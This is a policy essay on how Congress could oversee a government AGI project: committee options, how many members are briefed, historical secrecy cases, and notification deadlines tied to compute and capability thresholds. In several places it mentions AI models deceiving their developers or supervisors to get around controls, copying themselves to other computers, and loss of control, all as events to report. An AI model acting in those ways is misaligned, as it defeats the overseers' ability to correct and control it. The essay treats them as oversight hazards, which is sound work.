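The Senate created its intelligence committee in 1976 and the House followed in 1977, after investigations by Congress and the executive branch uncovered widespread abuses by the intelligence agencies. Until then, subcommittees of Armed Services and Appropriations had done most of the oversight. Both intelligence committees can write bills and have the same right the JCAE had to be kept fully and currently informed. They reserve seats for members of the appropriations, armed services, foreign affairs and judiciary committees, which gives them some links to the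 rest of Congress. The Senate committee has always been split almost evenly between the parties, with a vice chairman from the minority.

The existing intelligence committees could start overseeing an AGI project sooner than a new committee could. They already have secure rooms, staff with clearances and a good record of keeping secrets. Each chamber can also expand its own committee's jurisdiction by changing its rules, without the president's approval.

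The intelligence committees most obviously lack control of appropriations, so an agency that disappoints them may still get its budget from the defense appropriators. They have exclusive authority only over the CIA, the director of national intelligence and the main national intelligence program, and they share oversight of the intelligence offices of the Pentagon and other departments with the standing committees. They might currently have no jurisdiction over a project at an Energy Department laboratory that nobody had classed as intelligence.

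Members of the intelligence committees also sit on other committees, and the project would compete with spies, satellites and foreign crises for their time. Each intelligence committee would need a subcommittee with its own staff to follow the project full time.

### A temporary joint select committee

*Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post by Marsh for AI Futures, proposes a different kind of joint committee. AI Futures writes scenarios about advanced AI. The post isn't its official position, but a note says that most of its staff tentatively agree. Marsh wants a small Joint Select Committee on AGI, possibly limited to two years, to investigate the chance of an intelligence explosion, a runaway process in which AI improves AI. The committee would find out what AI companies are doing and how the country should prepare. It could hold hearings, subpoena the heads of those companies,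 including for confidential information, and hire staff who work only on AGI.

Few members of Congress understand AGI. A joint committee could bring together the best informed from both chambers, who could discuss classified information in a way the full House or Senate can't. Marsh thinks the obvious existing candidates, Senate Commerce and House Science, are too large and too busy, and that AGI affects every other committee's work. Unlike the executive branch, Congress is a large body with varied opinions, and an election doesn't replace all of it at once. Giving some of its members access to AGI development therefore makes it harder for a few people to keep control to themselves.

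Similar ideas spread quickly in late 2026. In September, Senator Ben Ray Luján called for a bipartisan select committee in the Senate (Keith, 2026, *Luján Calls for Bipartisan Senate Select Committee on AI*). After Democrats won both chambers in November, Senator Hickenlooper (2026), a Colorado Democrat, asked the two candidates for majority leader to consider a select committee with "the power and resources" to keep up with the technology. One of the candidates, Chris Van Hollen, answered with a plan for a bipartisan joint committee and stronger oversight by existing committees (Giella, 2026, *Chris Van Hollen unveils AI plan*). The Center for American Progress' *A Congressional Joint Select Committee on AI Is the Best Chance* backs a joint select committee as a response to AI that automates AI research.

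These proposals are mainly about companies and the public effects of AI. A committee that could question a chief executive might get much less information from the director of a classified government project. An agency can refuse a subpoena by claiming executive privilege, the president's right to keep some advice and deliberations confidential. The Justice Department, which answers to the president, decides whether to prosecute an official for contempt. A statutory right to information would help more than subpoena power. In his letter, Hickenlooper also hoped that the committee would help in "positioning Democrats as the party Americans trust". That goal is ordinary politics for a public committee, but it would make a Republican administration less willing to share secrets and Republican members less willing to join.

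Temporary committees have done their best work after something has gone wrong. Two of them investigated the Iran-contra affair, the secret arms deals of the 1980s, and issued a joint report. In 2002 the House and Senate intelligence committees held a joint inquiry into the September 11 attacks. But an AGI project would need monthly inspections for years. A two-year committee would lose much of its time to hiring and clearing staff, and officials could wait for it to expire.

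### Comparing the four

| Option | Expertise | Speed | Redundancy | Damage if a committee fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent joint committee | Could become the deepest, with long service and its own staff | Slow to create, then the fastest at passing laws | None, if its access is exclusive | Severe, because both chambers lose their view |
| Expanded intelligence committees | Strong on secrecy, weak on AI | Ready now, but two bills to reconcile | One committee in each chamber | Moderate, because the other chamber can still see |
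| Temporary joint select committee | Can recruit the best-informed members, then loses them | Fairly quick to create, slow to clear staff | Adds a view if the others keep theirs | Small while it lasts |
| Shared among existing committees | Broad, but the AI specialists may lack access | No setup, slow to act | Little, because each sees a different part | A gap that may go unnoticed |

Shared jurisdiction provides little redundancy even though it involves the most committees. If ten committees each see a different tenth of the project, no part gets a second opinion. For redundancy, at least two committees must read the same safety case and the same log of who changed the model's instructions. The executive branch will usually press for fewer committees. At its request, Congress in 1980 cut the number of committees that receive reports on covert action from eight to two.

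Supporters of a single committee reasonably reply that officials speak more freely to a small group and will tell ten committees nothing useful. Kaiser lists this among the arguments for a joint committee on intelligence, along with lower costs and clear accountability. But Strauss withheld information even from the JCAE, and the worst case matters more with AGI than with routine intelligence. If the only committee with access to the project stopped asking questions, nobody else in Congress would know enough to object when the project changed whom its AI obeyed.

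Split control of Congress, which the JCAE never faced in its 30 years, would also test a joint committee. With a Democratic House and a Republican Senate, the 1946 formula would give each party nine of the 18 seats, so neither could act without at least one vote from the other. That might encourage compromise, but it would also let one party block an inquiry in both chambers at once. With two separate committees, each chamber's majority could still investigate.

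### A rule for choosing

The choice of lead committee should depend on whether Congress creates the project by law and puts it in a single agency. If it does, a permanent joint committee makes sense, because the committee would have one agency to oversee and regular bills to write, conditions that suited the JCAE. Congress would also be in its strongest position to insist on the committee, since the president would want the law passed. The same law should give the committee a right to information from contractors as well as agencies, because companies might do most of the work.

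If the project grows inside existing agencies, or Congress only suspects that it has begun, the intelligence committees should lead. They already have a legal right to be informed about intelligence activities, and they can start without waiting for a president to sign anything. When the House adopts new rules in January 2027, it could extend its committee's jurisdiction to any program to develop AGI, anywhere in the government. The Senate could do the same by resolution. Congress could then use the annual defense or intelligence bill to make statutory changes, such as requiring the Energy Department and contractors to report.

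A temporary joint committee should supplement either arrangement. It could spend two years building knowledge, finding out how close the government's testing and contracting had come to a development project, and drafting the permanent committee's charter. It shouldn't be the only body with access to the project, because the project might well outlast it.

Whichever committee leads, a second one should receive the same material. If a joint committee leads, the two intelligence committees should receive it. If the intelligence committees lead, the armed services committees should receive it. This would also close most of the oversight gap between Title 10 and Title 50. Only the lead committee would write the project's bills, so the project would not need approval twice.

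The law should require the project to send documents to both committees at the same time. If the material went through the lead committee, its chair could hold back anything embarrassing, leaving the second committee in the same position as Symington on Armed Services. The second committee would also need its own cleared staff and the right to question officials without the lead committee's permission. CRS suggested in 2004 that the two intelligence committees could stay separate but meet as one panel for certain tasks, such as budget hearings. Joint briefings on the project would save officials' time while leaving each committee free to reach its own conclusions.

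The usual objection to a second committee is that it would let more people into the secret, but the record is fairly reassuring. Warner, who had good reason to worry about leaks, knew of no unauthorized disclosure from the four subcommittees that then oversaw the CIA, and he thought the JCAE's record was good as well. The greater risk may be that each committee becomes less careful because the other exists. To prevent that, each should have to send its own chamber a classified assessment every year, with the two staffs working separately on the parts about safety and obedience.

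The two committees will sometimes disagree, and the second will need a way to bring its objection to the full chamber. Both chambers can already meet in closed session. If the second committee thinks the lead committee is ignoring a dangerous change to the model, it should be able to force a closed session within a few days, even if the lead chair objects.

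## Deciding how many members are told

Two committees may have a right to the project's records without all their members seeing them. Presidents have often told only a few senior members of Congress, arguing that each additional person increases the risk of a leak. But a member who can't discuss a secret with anyone may be no more able to act on it than one who was never told. Congress has used four levels of access, which differ in how many members receive the information and what they may do with it.

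| Who learns the secret | Number of members | Notes, staff and lawyers | Talking to colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party leaders, usually with the heads of the intelligence committees | About 8 | Usually none | Only others in the group |
| Committee chairs and ranking members | 4 for intelligence, 8 for defense | Sometimes one or two senior aides | Usually not even their own committees |
| Full committees | 36 on the two intelligence committees in 2008 | Notes in locked storage, cleared staff and lawyers | The committee, or the chamber in closed session |
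| All members, in a secure room | 535 | Notes stay in the room, personal aides usually outside | Any other member, in a secure place |

Party leaders can go directly to the president and control what reaches the floor. Chairs can guide a bill through committee, but they have to ask colleagues to trust them without saying why. A full committee can hold a closed hearing, compare what different officials have told it and put restrictions in the classified annex of a bill. If Congress has to pass a law about the project, every member needs some access, or most of them will vote without understanding what they are voting on.

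Some members may not use a secure reading room even if it is open to all of them. Before the Iraq war vote in October 2002, all senators could read the classified intelligence estimate on Iraq's weapons. Aides who guarded the copies later told the Washington Post that no more than six senators had read past the summary. Officials may also tell a large audience less. In Statecraft's *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, Catie Edmondson, who covers Congress for the New York Times, joked that she expects a briefing for the whole House to do little more than show members Afghanistan on a map.

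Rotating committee seats would spread knowledge more slowly. Warner recounts that Representative Eugene McCarthy proposed this for the JCAE's House seats in 1956, objecting that only the committee's members knew about atomic matters. Rotation would have deprived the JCAE of some of the experience that made it effective.

### The Manhattan Project briefings

Until 1944 the Roosevelt administration paid for the atomic bomb with money that Congress had approved for other uses, such as the work of the Army Corps of Engineers. That year, worried that Germany was ahead, officials asked congressional leaders for funds directly. Edmondson found that only seven or eight members knew what the money was for. War Secretary Henry Stimson and the science adviser Vannevar Bush brought General George Marshall to the House meeting to impress the leaders. An hour before the Senate meeting, officials telephoned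 one senator and told him not to tell even his staff where he was going.

The leaders put $800 million into a military spending bill under the heading "expediting production", and Edmondson found no floor debate about it. Officials got the money and silence they had wanted. Senator Elmer Thomas, who attended the briefing, later wrote that he had never heard of fission before that day. Without an adviser or time to read, he could hardly have judged whether the plan was sound.

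The pressure came from members outside the group. In February 1945 Under Secretary of War Robert Patterson warned Stimson of "growing restlessness and impatience" in Congress (Patterson, 1945, *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*). The project then employed 120,000 people, and constituents were passing on rumors of waste. Patterson also reported that the department had already refused to let Senator Harry Truman's investigating committee visit the plant in Washington state. Two weeks before the memorandum, officials had told a House subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion. They declined to answer several other questions, and the subcommittee didn't object.

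Representative Albert Engel, a Republican on the subcommittee for military spending, did object. Patterson met him and two colleagues and told them that he himself didn't know the nature of the project. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, housing and roads, which he thought would satisfy Engel for the time being. Engel also wanted to see the Tennessee site, and he eventually visited after Roosevelt and then Truman approved the trip.

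Edmondson found signs of doubt in Congress only from Engel and Truman, neither of whom knew about the bomb. Engel asked about waste, which was all he could see. The members who did know had promised to discourage questions, so they were the least likely to ask about the weapon itself, though they were best placed to do so.

### The Gang of Eight rule

Congress created the modern version of leaders-only notice in 1980, when it looked like an improvement. President Carter had hidden the attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran from the intelligence committees until it was over. Birch Bayh, who chaired the Senate committee, suggested that future presidents tell a smaller group of members, so that at least someone in Congress would know. The Congressional Research Service's *Sensitive Covert Action Notifications* (2013) traces the rule's later history.

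The U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions* normally requires the president to report a covert action in writing to both intelligence committees before it starts. If the president decides that limiting access is essential because of "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests of the United States", the president may report only to the Gang of Eight: the Speaker, the House minority leader, the two Senate leaders, and the chairs and ranking members of the intelligence committees. The president may add other congressional leaders.

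The president must give the eight a written statement of the reasons for restricting the report. Within 180 days, the president must either open the report to every member of the two committees or give a new statement of reasons for keeping it closed. The new statement goes to the same eight people, although according to the Congressional Research Service's summary it goes to the full committees. The law doesn't limit how many times a president can renew the restriction. While the report is restricted, the other committee members learn that it exists and get a general description of it. The president must also record which members received the report and when.

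The 1980 law gave Congress no power to veto a covert action, and Senator Howard Baker made sure that the text included this limit. Supporters of telling only eight members say those members can still object to the president or persuade Congress to withhold money. But the CIA can start an operation from a reserve fund that Congress refills each year, and to stop Congress from refilling it, the eight would have to persuade members who hadn't been told about the operation. Critics add that the eight can't take notes, consult a lawyer or discuss the matter with other committee members.

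The sponsors in 1980 expected the eight to decide for themselves when to tell the full committees, under procedures the committees would write. The committees' rules don't appear to include such procedures, and the Congressional Research Service couldn't establish whether the eight had ever made that decision. In 2009 the House intelligence committee tried to give the committees the power to limit briefings. President Obama's advisers said they would recommend a veto, and the House accepted the Senate's milder changes, including the 180-day review.

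This rule covers only covert actions, so most of an AGI project would fall outside it. Training a model doesn't influence conditions abroad in the way the legal definition requires, though a secret hacking operation that used the model might. Activities that aren't covert actions would come under other rules, some of which protect Congress's access less well.

### Waived programs and oral briefings

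For sensitive intelligence work other than covert action, officials often brief just the chairs and ranking members of the two intelligence committees, a group known as the Gang of Four. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community* (2023), this is a custom that no statute requires and neither committee's rules mention. Observers described older briefings of this kind as oral and often cursory, with at most one or two senior staff allowed to attend.

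Limited notice has a firmer legal basis for special access programs at the Pentagon. When the defense secretary waives part of the normal report, the U.S. Code requires the secretary to give the missing information and the reason for the waiver to the chair and ranking member of each of the four defense committees. Eight members would therefore know, usually a different eight from the Gang of Eight. The waiver clause doesn't require written notice, so they could get a spoken briefing with nothing to reread later. It also sets no date for telling other members.

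Moving the project to another agency would again change which members are told. The U.S. Code lets the head of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees the nuclear weapons laboratories, limit reports to the same chairs and ranking members. That official can also waive the usual 30-day wait before a program starts. For many other civilian agencies, the U.S. Code requires notice to congressional leaders. A president could therefore influence which members found out by choosing which agency runs the project.

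### The briefings after 2001

On October 25, 2001, White House officials and NSA director Michael Hayden told four members of Congress that the agency had begun intercepting some Americans' international communications without warrants. The four were Nancy Pelosi and Porter Goss of the House intelligence committee and Bob Graham and Richard Shelby of the Senate's. The Federation of American Scientists' *New Light on Intelligence Notifications to Congress* identifies them as the Gang of Four. The NSA counts about 49 briefings for members and their staff by January 2007, but only 17 took place before the press revealed the program in December 2005.

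Hayden later said that nobody at these briefings had ever suggested stopping the program, but that does not necessarily mean that the members approved. In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, by then the Senate committee's vice chairman, sent Vice President Cheney a handwritten letter saying that he could neither evaluate nor endorse the program without help from staff or lawyers. He kept a sealed copy of the letter, and the program continued.

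Members couldn't consult a committee lawyer about the program, though an experienced one would probably have quickly found a serious omission in its legal justification. From October 2001 to May 2003, John Yoo was the only Justice Department lawyer writing opinions on whether the program was legal. He reasoned that the 1978 surveillance law didn't expressly apply to wartime operations. His opinions left out a section of that law allowing 15 days of interception without a warrant after Congress declares war, which suggests that the law does apply in wartime. Two lawyers who gained access in 2003 noticed the omission and other serious problems. Their dispute with the White House nearly led several senior officials to resign in March 2004.

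The CIA was similarly restrictive about its secret detention and brutal interrogation of terrorism suspects. The Senate intelligence committee's study, released in 2014, found that the agency told the committee's chairman and vice chairman about the techniques in September 2002, after it had begun using them. It told the other members only on September 6, 2006, the day President Bush announced the program publicly. Jane Harman, the senior Democrat on the House committee, urged the CIA in a February 2003 letter not to destroy its interrogation videotapes, but the agency destroyed them in 2005.

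Officials later disagreed on whether the law had allowed such narrow notice. According to FAS, Dennis Blair, the director of national intelligence, told the Senate that neither program had been a covert action and that neither should have come under the Gang of Eight rule, but Hayden disagreed. The label matters because a president who can choose whether to call a program a covert action can also choose which members are told.

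These two cases are stronger evidence against narrow briefings than the Manhattan Project is. The members in 1944 had agreed to help hide a program they supported. Rockefeller and Harman had doubts and put them in writing, but couldn't get anyone with more power to look at the problem.

### Whether telling more members causes leaks

The wartime atomic bomb project weakens the argument that Congress is to blame for leaks. Officials told only a few members about the project, and it still had more than 1,500 leaks (Aftergood, 2014, *“Ingenuity” Could Not Prevent Atom Bomb Espionage*). Soviet agents were working inside the project, though its official historians wrongly wrote in 1944 that prompt action had kept any substantial information from foreign spies.

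Even the tiny congressional group had a leak. Speaker Sam Rayburn saw one of the informed members talking to a reporter, noticed that the member looked guilty, and took the reporter aside. Rayburn said a good American wouldn't write about it, and the reporter didn't. A Speaker today probably couldn't count on a reporter to hold back.

Executive officials may leak intelligence to support or sink a policy, or to win over Congress and the public, according to *The Problem of Leaks*. In April 1986 Dave Durenberger, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, said that the executive branch was largely to blame for damaging disclosures (Engelberg 1986, *Senator Attacks Secrecy Breaches*). He had an obvious interest in saying so, but his own party held the White House, and more than 4 million people had access to secrets, according to *Plugging the Torrent of Secrets*, a Los Angeles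 Times opinion article from that year.

Members of Congress sometimes disclose secrets. In 1995 Robert Torricelli, who sat on the House intelligence committee, revealed that a Guatemalan colonel linked to two killings had been a paid CIA informant. He did so deliberately because he thought the CIA had done something wrong. Warner had worried that members who opposed an operation like the Bay of Pigs invasion might lose the argument in private and then take it to the public. He thought full-time committee staff might be a greater danger, since one of them might someday publish a book.

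This evidence doesn't give a leak rate, because investigators rarely identify the leaker, and so few members have access that a low total is weak evidence of how careful each one is. It does suggest that the number of legislators told is a small part of the leak risk. An AGI project would probably involve thousands of employees and contractors. Adding 30 or 40 members of Congress would hardly change the odds of a leak, especially since they would need test results, safety cases and records of who controls the model, but not the model weights or training methods.

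Poor briefings can also cause disclosures. After officials briefed senators on the 2020 strike that killed the Iranian general Qassem Soleimani, Mike Lee described on television what he had asked and how they had answered. He didn't reveal anything classified, but Edmondson has noticed that lawmakers often say more when they think officials have held back.

### What other parliaments can learn

Most other democracies have a committee for secret matters, but few of those committees have a legal right to hear about an operation before it is over. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, examined oversight bodies in the United States, Britain, Australia, France, Germany and India. They wanted to know which could receive notice, within 72 hours of approval, that a government was deploying a cyber weapon able to act without human sign-off. They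 scored each body on five points:

- a legal right to classified material;
- the power to compel its release;
- closed sessions;
- the power to publish findings;
- a mandate that covers AI or cyber operations.

Five of the six bodies have a right to some classified material and can meet in private, while India's defense committee has neither power. But many of the laws that give access exclude information about current operations. Malik and colleagues concluded that at most one body, the pair of American intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notice today, and then only for operations under Title 50. They suggest that governments agreed to share secrets on the understanding that legislators wouldn't second-guess operations in progress.

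In Britain, the Intelligence and Security Committee can examine a particular operation if both it and the prime minister are satisfied that the operation is no longer under way. The prime minister can therefore block scrutiny of their own government. Malik and colleagues treat this as a bar on examining current operations, which is slightly too strong. The same part of the 2013 law lets the prime minister ask the committee to look at an operation and lets the agencies volunteer information, though the committee can't insist on either.

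Australian law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed, from the joint intelligence committee's functions altogether. France withholds information about current operations, and the government's instructions about them, from its parliamentary intelligence delegation. Germany's parliamentary control panel oversees three intelligence services but not the armed forces' cyber units, and the government can sometimes refuse it information.

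Canada, which wasn't among the six, has a more useful rule. Its National Security and Intelligence Committee of Parliamentarians may review any national security activity unless the activity is ongoing and the responsible minister decides that a review would harm security. The minister must give reasons, and the block ends when the activity does. Malik and colleagues would add a duty to hand over the record when the activity is approved, so the committee would have the file even if a minister postponed the review.

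The researchers based the scores on their own reading of the laws. As a check, they had a large language model score the same bodies in three separate runs, without seeing the paper. The runs agreed closely with one another overall, with a kappa of 0.82 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but much less on the power to compel (0.24). They matched the researchers' scores exactly in 53% of cases and came within one step in 94%. The researchers' scores were generally more generous. On whether a body could receive material about a current or proposed operation, all three runs scored the United States yes, Germany partial and the other four no.

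Malik and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't replace a second human scorer. Three runs of one model can easily make the same mistake, as perhaps happened in reading British law. The Australian exclusion is clear enough from the text that it doesn't depend on the scoring.

These rules would work poorly for an AGI project, which could run for years. A British prime minister might call it an ongoing operation the whole time. Even Canada's temporary block could last as long as the project. A country copying the Canadian rule would need to end the delay by a fixed date, even if the activity is still under way.

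### A default tier and a deadline

By default, all members of both the lead committee and the second committee should receive written notice, and each committee should have cleared lawyers and technical staff. Before Congress votes on starting the project, whom its AI obeys, or its domestic use, every member of Congress should be able to read the relevant documents in a secure room. Few may do so, but those who doubt the committees' account could check it.

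Only details that would endanger a particular operation or source, such as which foreign network the project's AI had entered, should go to a smaller group of members. The project's existence, its test results, the safety board's votes and any change in whom the model obeys should never be limited to that group. Eight leaders could receive the protected details, as long as they could keep notes in a committee safe, talk to one another and each bring a cleared lawyer and a technical aide.

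That restriction should end after 30 days. The eight could extend it once, by 30 days, if a majority agreed, including at least one member of each party. When it ended, the full committees would get the file automatically. The existing 180-day period would be far too long for AI. At the 30-fold research speed-up that Hastings-Woodhouse considers, 180 days would cover nearly 15 years of work at today's pace. Even 60 days would cover about five years, so test results and board votes shouldn't be delayed at all.

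Some operations would last longer than 60 days, and a president could fairly object that wider notice might put agents at risk. The file could then omit names and locations. Presidents would probably resist the deadline anyway, because they couldn't renew the restriction themselves. Obama accepted the 180-day review, which leaves renewal to the president, but his advisers had opposed letting the committees decide who was briefed. The law already tells the committees to write procedures, so they could require their own chairs to share restricted notices after 60 days, but officials might then tell the chairs less. A statute would be safer, and Congress would have the best chance of getting one when the president needed its vote to create the project.

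## Writing notification duties that capabilities trigger

Rules about who may see a notice matter only if the project sends one, so Congress also has to define the events the project must report. Some of these will be decisions, such as starting a training run, which officials can report before they act. Others will be discoveries, such as finding that a model can break into a secure network, which officials can report only afterward and only if someone has run the test.

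### The deadlines Congress already sets

Most existing notice laws deal with decisions. The covert action law requires a report before the operation starts. If the president has no time to put the approval, called a finding, in writing first, the U.S. Code allows 48 hours to do so. A finding cannot approve an action that has already happened. The rule for other significant intelligence activities is looser, generally giving agencies 14 days to report. The Congressional Research Service says the 14 days begin with a "final determination" that the activity is reportable. Each agency makes that determination for itself.

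The military mostly reports to Congress after it acts. The U.S. Code's *Notification requirements for sensitive military operations* gives the defense secretary 48 hours after a sensitive operation, such as a raid to capture a particular person, to notify the defense committees in writing. The Code applies the same limit to sensitive cyber operations and to any use of a cyber weapon. The committees hear about other offensive cyber operations in quarterly briefings.

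New special access programs are an exception. The Pentagon can't start one until 30 days after it has told the defense committees, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *Title 10, §119*. Many civilian agencies face a similar wait, and the U.S. Code also bars them from spending money on a new program until the agency head has briefed congressional leaders.

| Activity | Law | Deadline | What starts the clock |
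|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | Before it begins | The president's approval |
| Covert action without prior notice | 50 U.S.C. 3093 | "Timely" | The president's choice not to give notice first |
| Other significant intelligence activity | 50 U.S.C. 3092 | 14 days | The agency's own finding that it should report |
| Sensitive military operation | 10 U.S.C. 130f | 48 hours | The operation |
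| Sensitive military cyber operation | 10 U.S.C. 395 | 48 hours | The operation, if officials rate a risk medium or high |
| Use of a cyber weapon | 10 U.S.C. 396 | 48 hours | The use |
| Other offensive military cyber operations | 10 U.S.C. 484 | Quarterly | The calendar |
| New special access program | 10 U.S.C. 119 | 30 days before it begins | The plan to start it |

Officials can influence several of these triggers. A cyber operation usually counts as sensitive only if officials see a medium or high risk of, for example, political retaliation, detection or unintended damage. An officer who rates every risk as low can leave the operation for the quarterly briefing. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that the cyber rule also leaves oversight unchanged for operations that prepare for a later conventional attack.

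None of these laws fits an AGI project well. If the Pentagon ran it as a special access program, the defense committees would hear about it 30 days before it began. The next report guaranteed by the U.S. Code's *Special access programs* is the annual one, due by March 1. If the project began in April and a model learned in June to copy itself to other computers, the committees might not hear about it under that law for another nine months.

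### Ten months of "timely" notice

Since 1980, the law has let a president who gives the intelligence committees no prior notice of a covert action inform them later, "in a timely fashion". On January 17, 1986, President Reagan signed a finding that authorized the secret transfer of missiles to Iran and told the CIA not to inform Congress. The committees learned about it in November, after a Lebanese magazine exposed the deals. In December, the Justice Department concluded that "timely" left the president almost complete freedom to choose when to notify Congress.

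The Congressional Research Service (2006) describes a 1986 agreement between CIA director William Casey and the Senate intelligence committee, which was trying to get better notice. Casey promised to notify the committee before any ongoing operation supplied significant military equipment for the first time. He reportedly signed the agreement several months after the Iran finding, and he was hiding that kind of transfer from the committee at the time.

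Congress rewrote the law in 1991 but kept the phrase. The negotiators said they took it to mean "within a few days", and President George H. W. Bush had written that he intended to act that way. The negotiators also conceded that a statute couldn't stop a president from claiming a constitutional right to wait longer.

The flexibility had a serious justification, because early notice of a hostage rescue could get people killed. That justification hardly applies to a test result, which puts no agent in danger, so a law for the AGI project should set the notification deadline in hours. It should also require regular reports even when nothing has happened, because for ten months in 1986 the committees couldn't tell whether Casey was silent because he had nothing to report.

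### How much can change during a delay

Time horizons, as measured by the AI evaluator METR, offer a way to compare deadlines. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (2026), METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on its largely software tasks, and that public models had reached as much as 27 hours. At that pace, the time horizon after *t* months is its starting value multiplied by 2 to the power *t*/3.6.

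| Delay | Task length at the end of it | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 2% longer | 27.5 hours |
| 14 days | 9% longer | 29.5 hours |
| 30 days | 21% longer | 33 hours |
| One quarter | 1.8 times as long | 48 hours |
| 180 days | 3.1 times as long | 84 hours |
| Ten months | 6.9 times as long | 185 hours |
| One year | 10 times as long | 270 hours |

A committee notified within 72 hours is discussing roughly the same model that the staff tested. With quarterly reports, it may be discussing a model that has since been replaced, and with yearly reports it is mostly reading about past models. During ten months of silence like that of 1986, the tasks that models can complete would now grow from ones that take a person three or four days to ones that take more than a month.

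In practice, progress comes in jumps as new models finish training, so a given three-day period could bring a large improvement or none. Also, METR's figures are for public models, and the project's own models might be ahead of them.

The frequency of testing matters more than the exact reporting deadline. If the project tests once a quarter and reports within 72 hours, a new capability could go unreported for about 94 days. Cutting the deadline to 24 hours would shorten that by two days, while testing monthly would shorten it by about 60.

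A deadline written for today's pace could also become too long. At Hastings-Woodhouse's 30-fold speed-up, 72 hours would contain as much research as 90 days do now. Progress might not accelerate as much as research, since training still takes time and computers, but the law should shorten the deadline automatically as the speed-up grows.

### Calendar, compute and capability triggers

Hastings-Woodhouse would require the project's technical teams to report at fixed intervals (such as every quarter), whenever effective compute grows by a set multiple, and whenever a model shows an ability on a prepared list. The proposal doesn't send these reports to Congress, so the law would have to add the two committees as recipients.

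A calendar trigger is the hardest to evade because anyone can see that a report is late. But it can't respond to unexpected events, and an urgent problem can look routine when it appears in a scheduled report.

Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in algorithms. Hastings-Woodhouse reported in September 2025 that OpenAI's safety framework called for new tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. If effective compute grew a hundredfold, those rules would require six, three and two rounds of tests, respectively. Companies revise their frameworks, so a statute shouldn't just refer to them. But testing at every doubling is a sensible choice for a project with few models and large risks.

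A compute trigger allows notice in advance because managers know the size of a training run before they start it. But someone has to estimate how much the algorithms have improved, and an optimistic or pessimistic estimate can change whether a run crosses the threshold. A trigger based on training compute also misses models that become more capable when they get more computing power for a single problem. The law should therefore also limit the computing power that a model may use on one task without a new notice.

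Listed capabilities are the triggers closest to the harms Congress cares about, but they are also the hardest to define. In 2025, Anthropic hadn't yet specified which abilities would put a model at its next safety level. xAI named the tests it would use but not the scores that would require action. Outside researchers at the University of California, Berkeley's Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity had gone further, proposing thresholds in eight categories, including weapons, autonomy and deception. Hastings-Woodhouse still expected that a project would need a major research effort to define its own thresholds, and would set the reporting levels very conservatively in the meantime.

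The project should have to report an ability well before it reaches the level that would require work to stop. Suppose the board would halt development once a model could do research tasks that take a skilled person 200 hours. At the growth rate METR measured, a reporting level of 100 hours would give Congress about 3.6 months of warning, and a level of 160 hours would give it about five weeks. Abilities such as deceiving supervisors can't be measured in hours, so the first credible sign of one should trigger a report.

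### What recent bills would and wouldn't supply

The FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House, has the most detailed reporting rules. It covers models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including later fine-tuning, and puts heavier duties on developers with large revenues and AI spending. A developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to the Commerce Department. If the incident posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer would have 24 hours to tell law enforcement. Every three months, large developers would also summarize the risks of using their own models internally.

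These duties would not apply to the project. They cover entities operating in interstate or foreign commerce, and the bill's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful federal government activity. A company working for the project might still owe reports on its commercial models, but those would go to the Commerce Department. Congress would get one report a year, starting in 2028, with the incidents anonymized and combined.

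Several parts of the bill would still work well in a law for the project. Its list of incidents is short and concrete: theft or alteration of the weights, actual catastrophic harm, loss of control, and deception by a model to get around its developer's controls. The 72 hours start when the developer has facts that support a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred, so managers couldn't push back the deadline by postponing a formal conclusion. The independent organizations assessing the largest developers would have seven days to report to the government and the company, at the same time, that new abilities had invalidated an earlier assessment.

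The compute threshold is a poor model for Congress to copy. Commerce officials could raise it but never lower it, and would have to review it only every two years. Raising it makes sense for an industry in which computing gets cheaper and harmless models grow larger. But better algorithms also make smaller models more dangerous, and officials couldn't lower the threshold in response. Fines of up to $1 million a day would also have almost no effect on a federal agency, which would pay them to the government out of federal funds.

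The list of incidents will also need revision. Kelley (2026) reported in *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted to add wording on containment after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would create a classified testing program in the Energy Department. The program would also propose options for dealing with artificial superintelligence, including nationalization. Congress would receive the first plan after 360 days and updates every year after that, but it would get no separate notice if a test found something alarming in between.

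The U.S. Senate's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), as the intelligence committee reported it in May, has a better starting point for its notification deadline. The director of national intelligence would have 48 hours to notify the committees after a *decision* to cut back intelligence sharing with Israel, Ukraine or Taiwan. The bill also calls for a report every 180 days on new uses of AI that the agencies are considering for the coming year. An AGI law could combine early reports on plans with a short notification deadline that starts with the decision.

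### The 72-hour proposal and its main flaw

Malik and colleagues would limit their 72-hour notice for autonomous cyber weapons to offensive use that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would confirm that officials had established who was deploying the system and who commanded it, and that they had weighed the likely harm against the military purpose. It would also describe the target and the foreseeable side effects, but it wouldn't contain the underlying evidence.

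Part of the case for requiring a notice for each deployment is that American law requires a 48-hour notice for a raid on one person but only a quarterly briefing for cyber operations. This overstates the difference, since separate 48-hour rules for sensitive cyber operations and cyber weapons date back to 2017. But those rules require notice only after the event, and the rule for sensitive operations depends on how officials rate the risk, so a notice for each deployment would still be an improvement.

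The main flaw, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge, is that the duty begins only when the government itself concludes that it has established command responsibility for the system. An executive can therefore avoid giving notice without lying, by never completing the review that would reach that conclusion. They propose attaching the duty to the authorization of the deployment instead. Someone has to approve an attack before it happens, so a record exists even if no one completes the later review.

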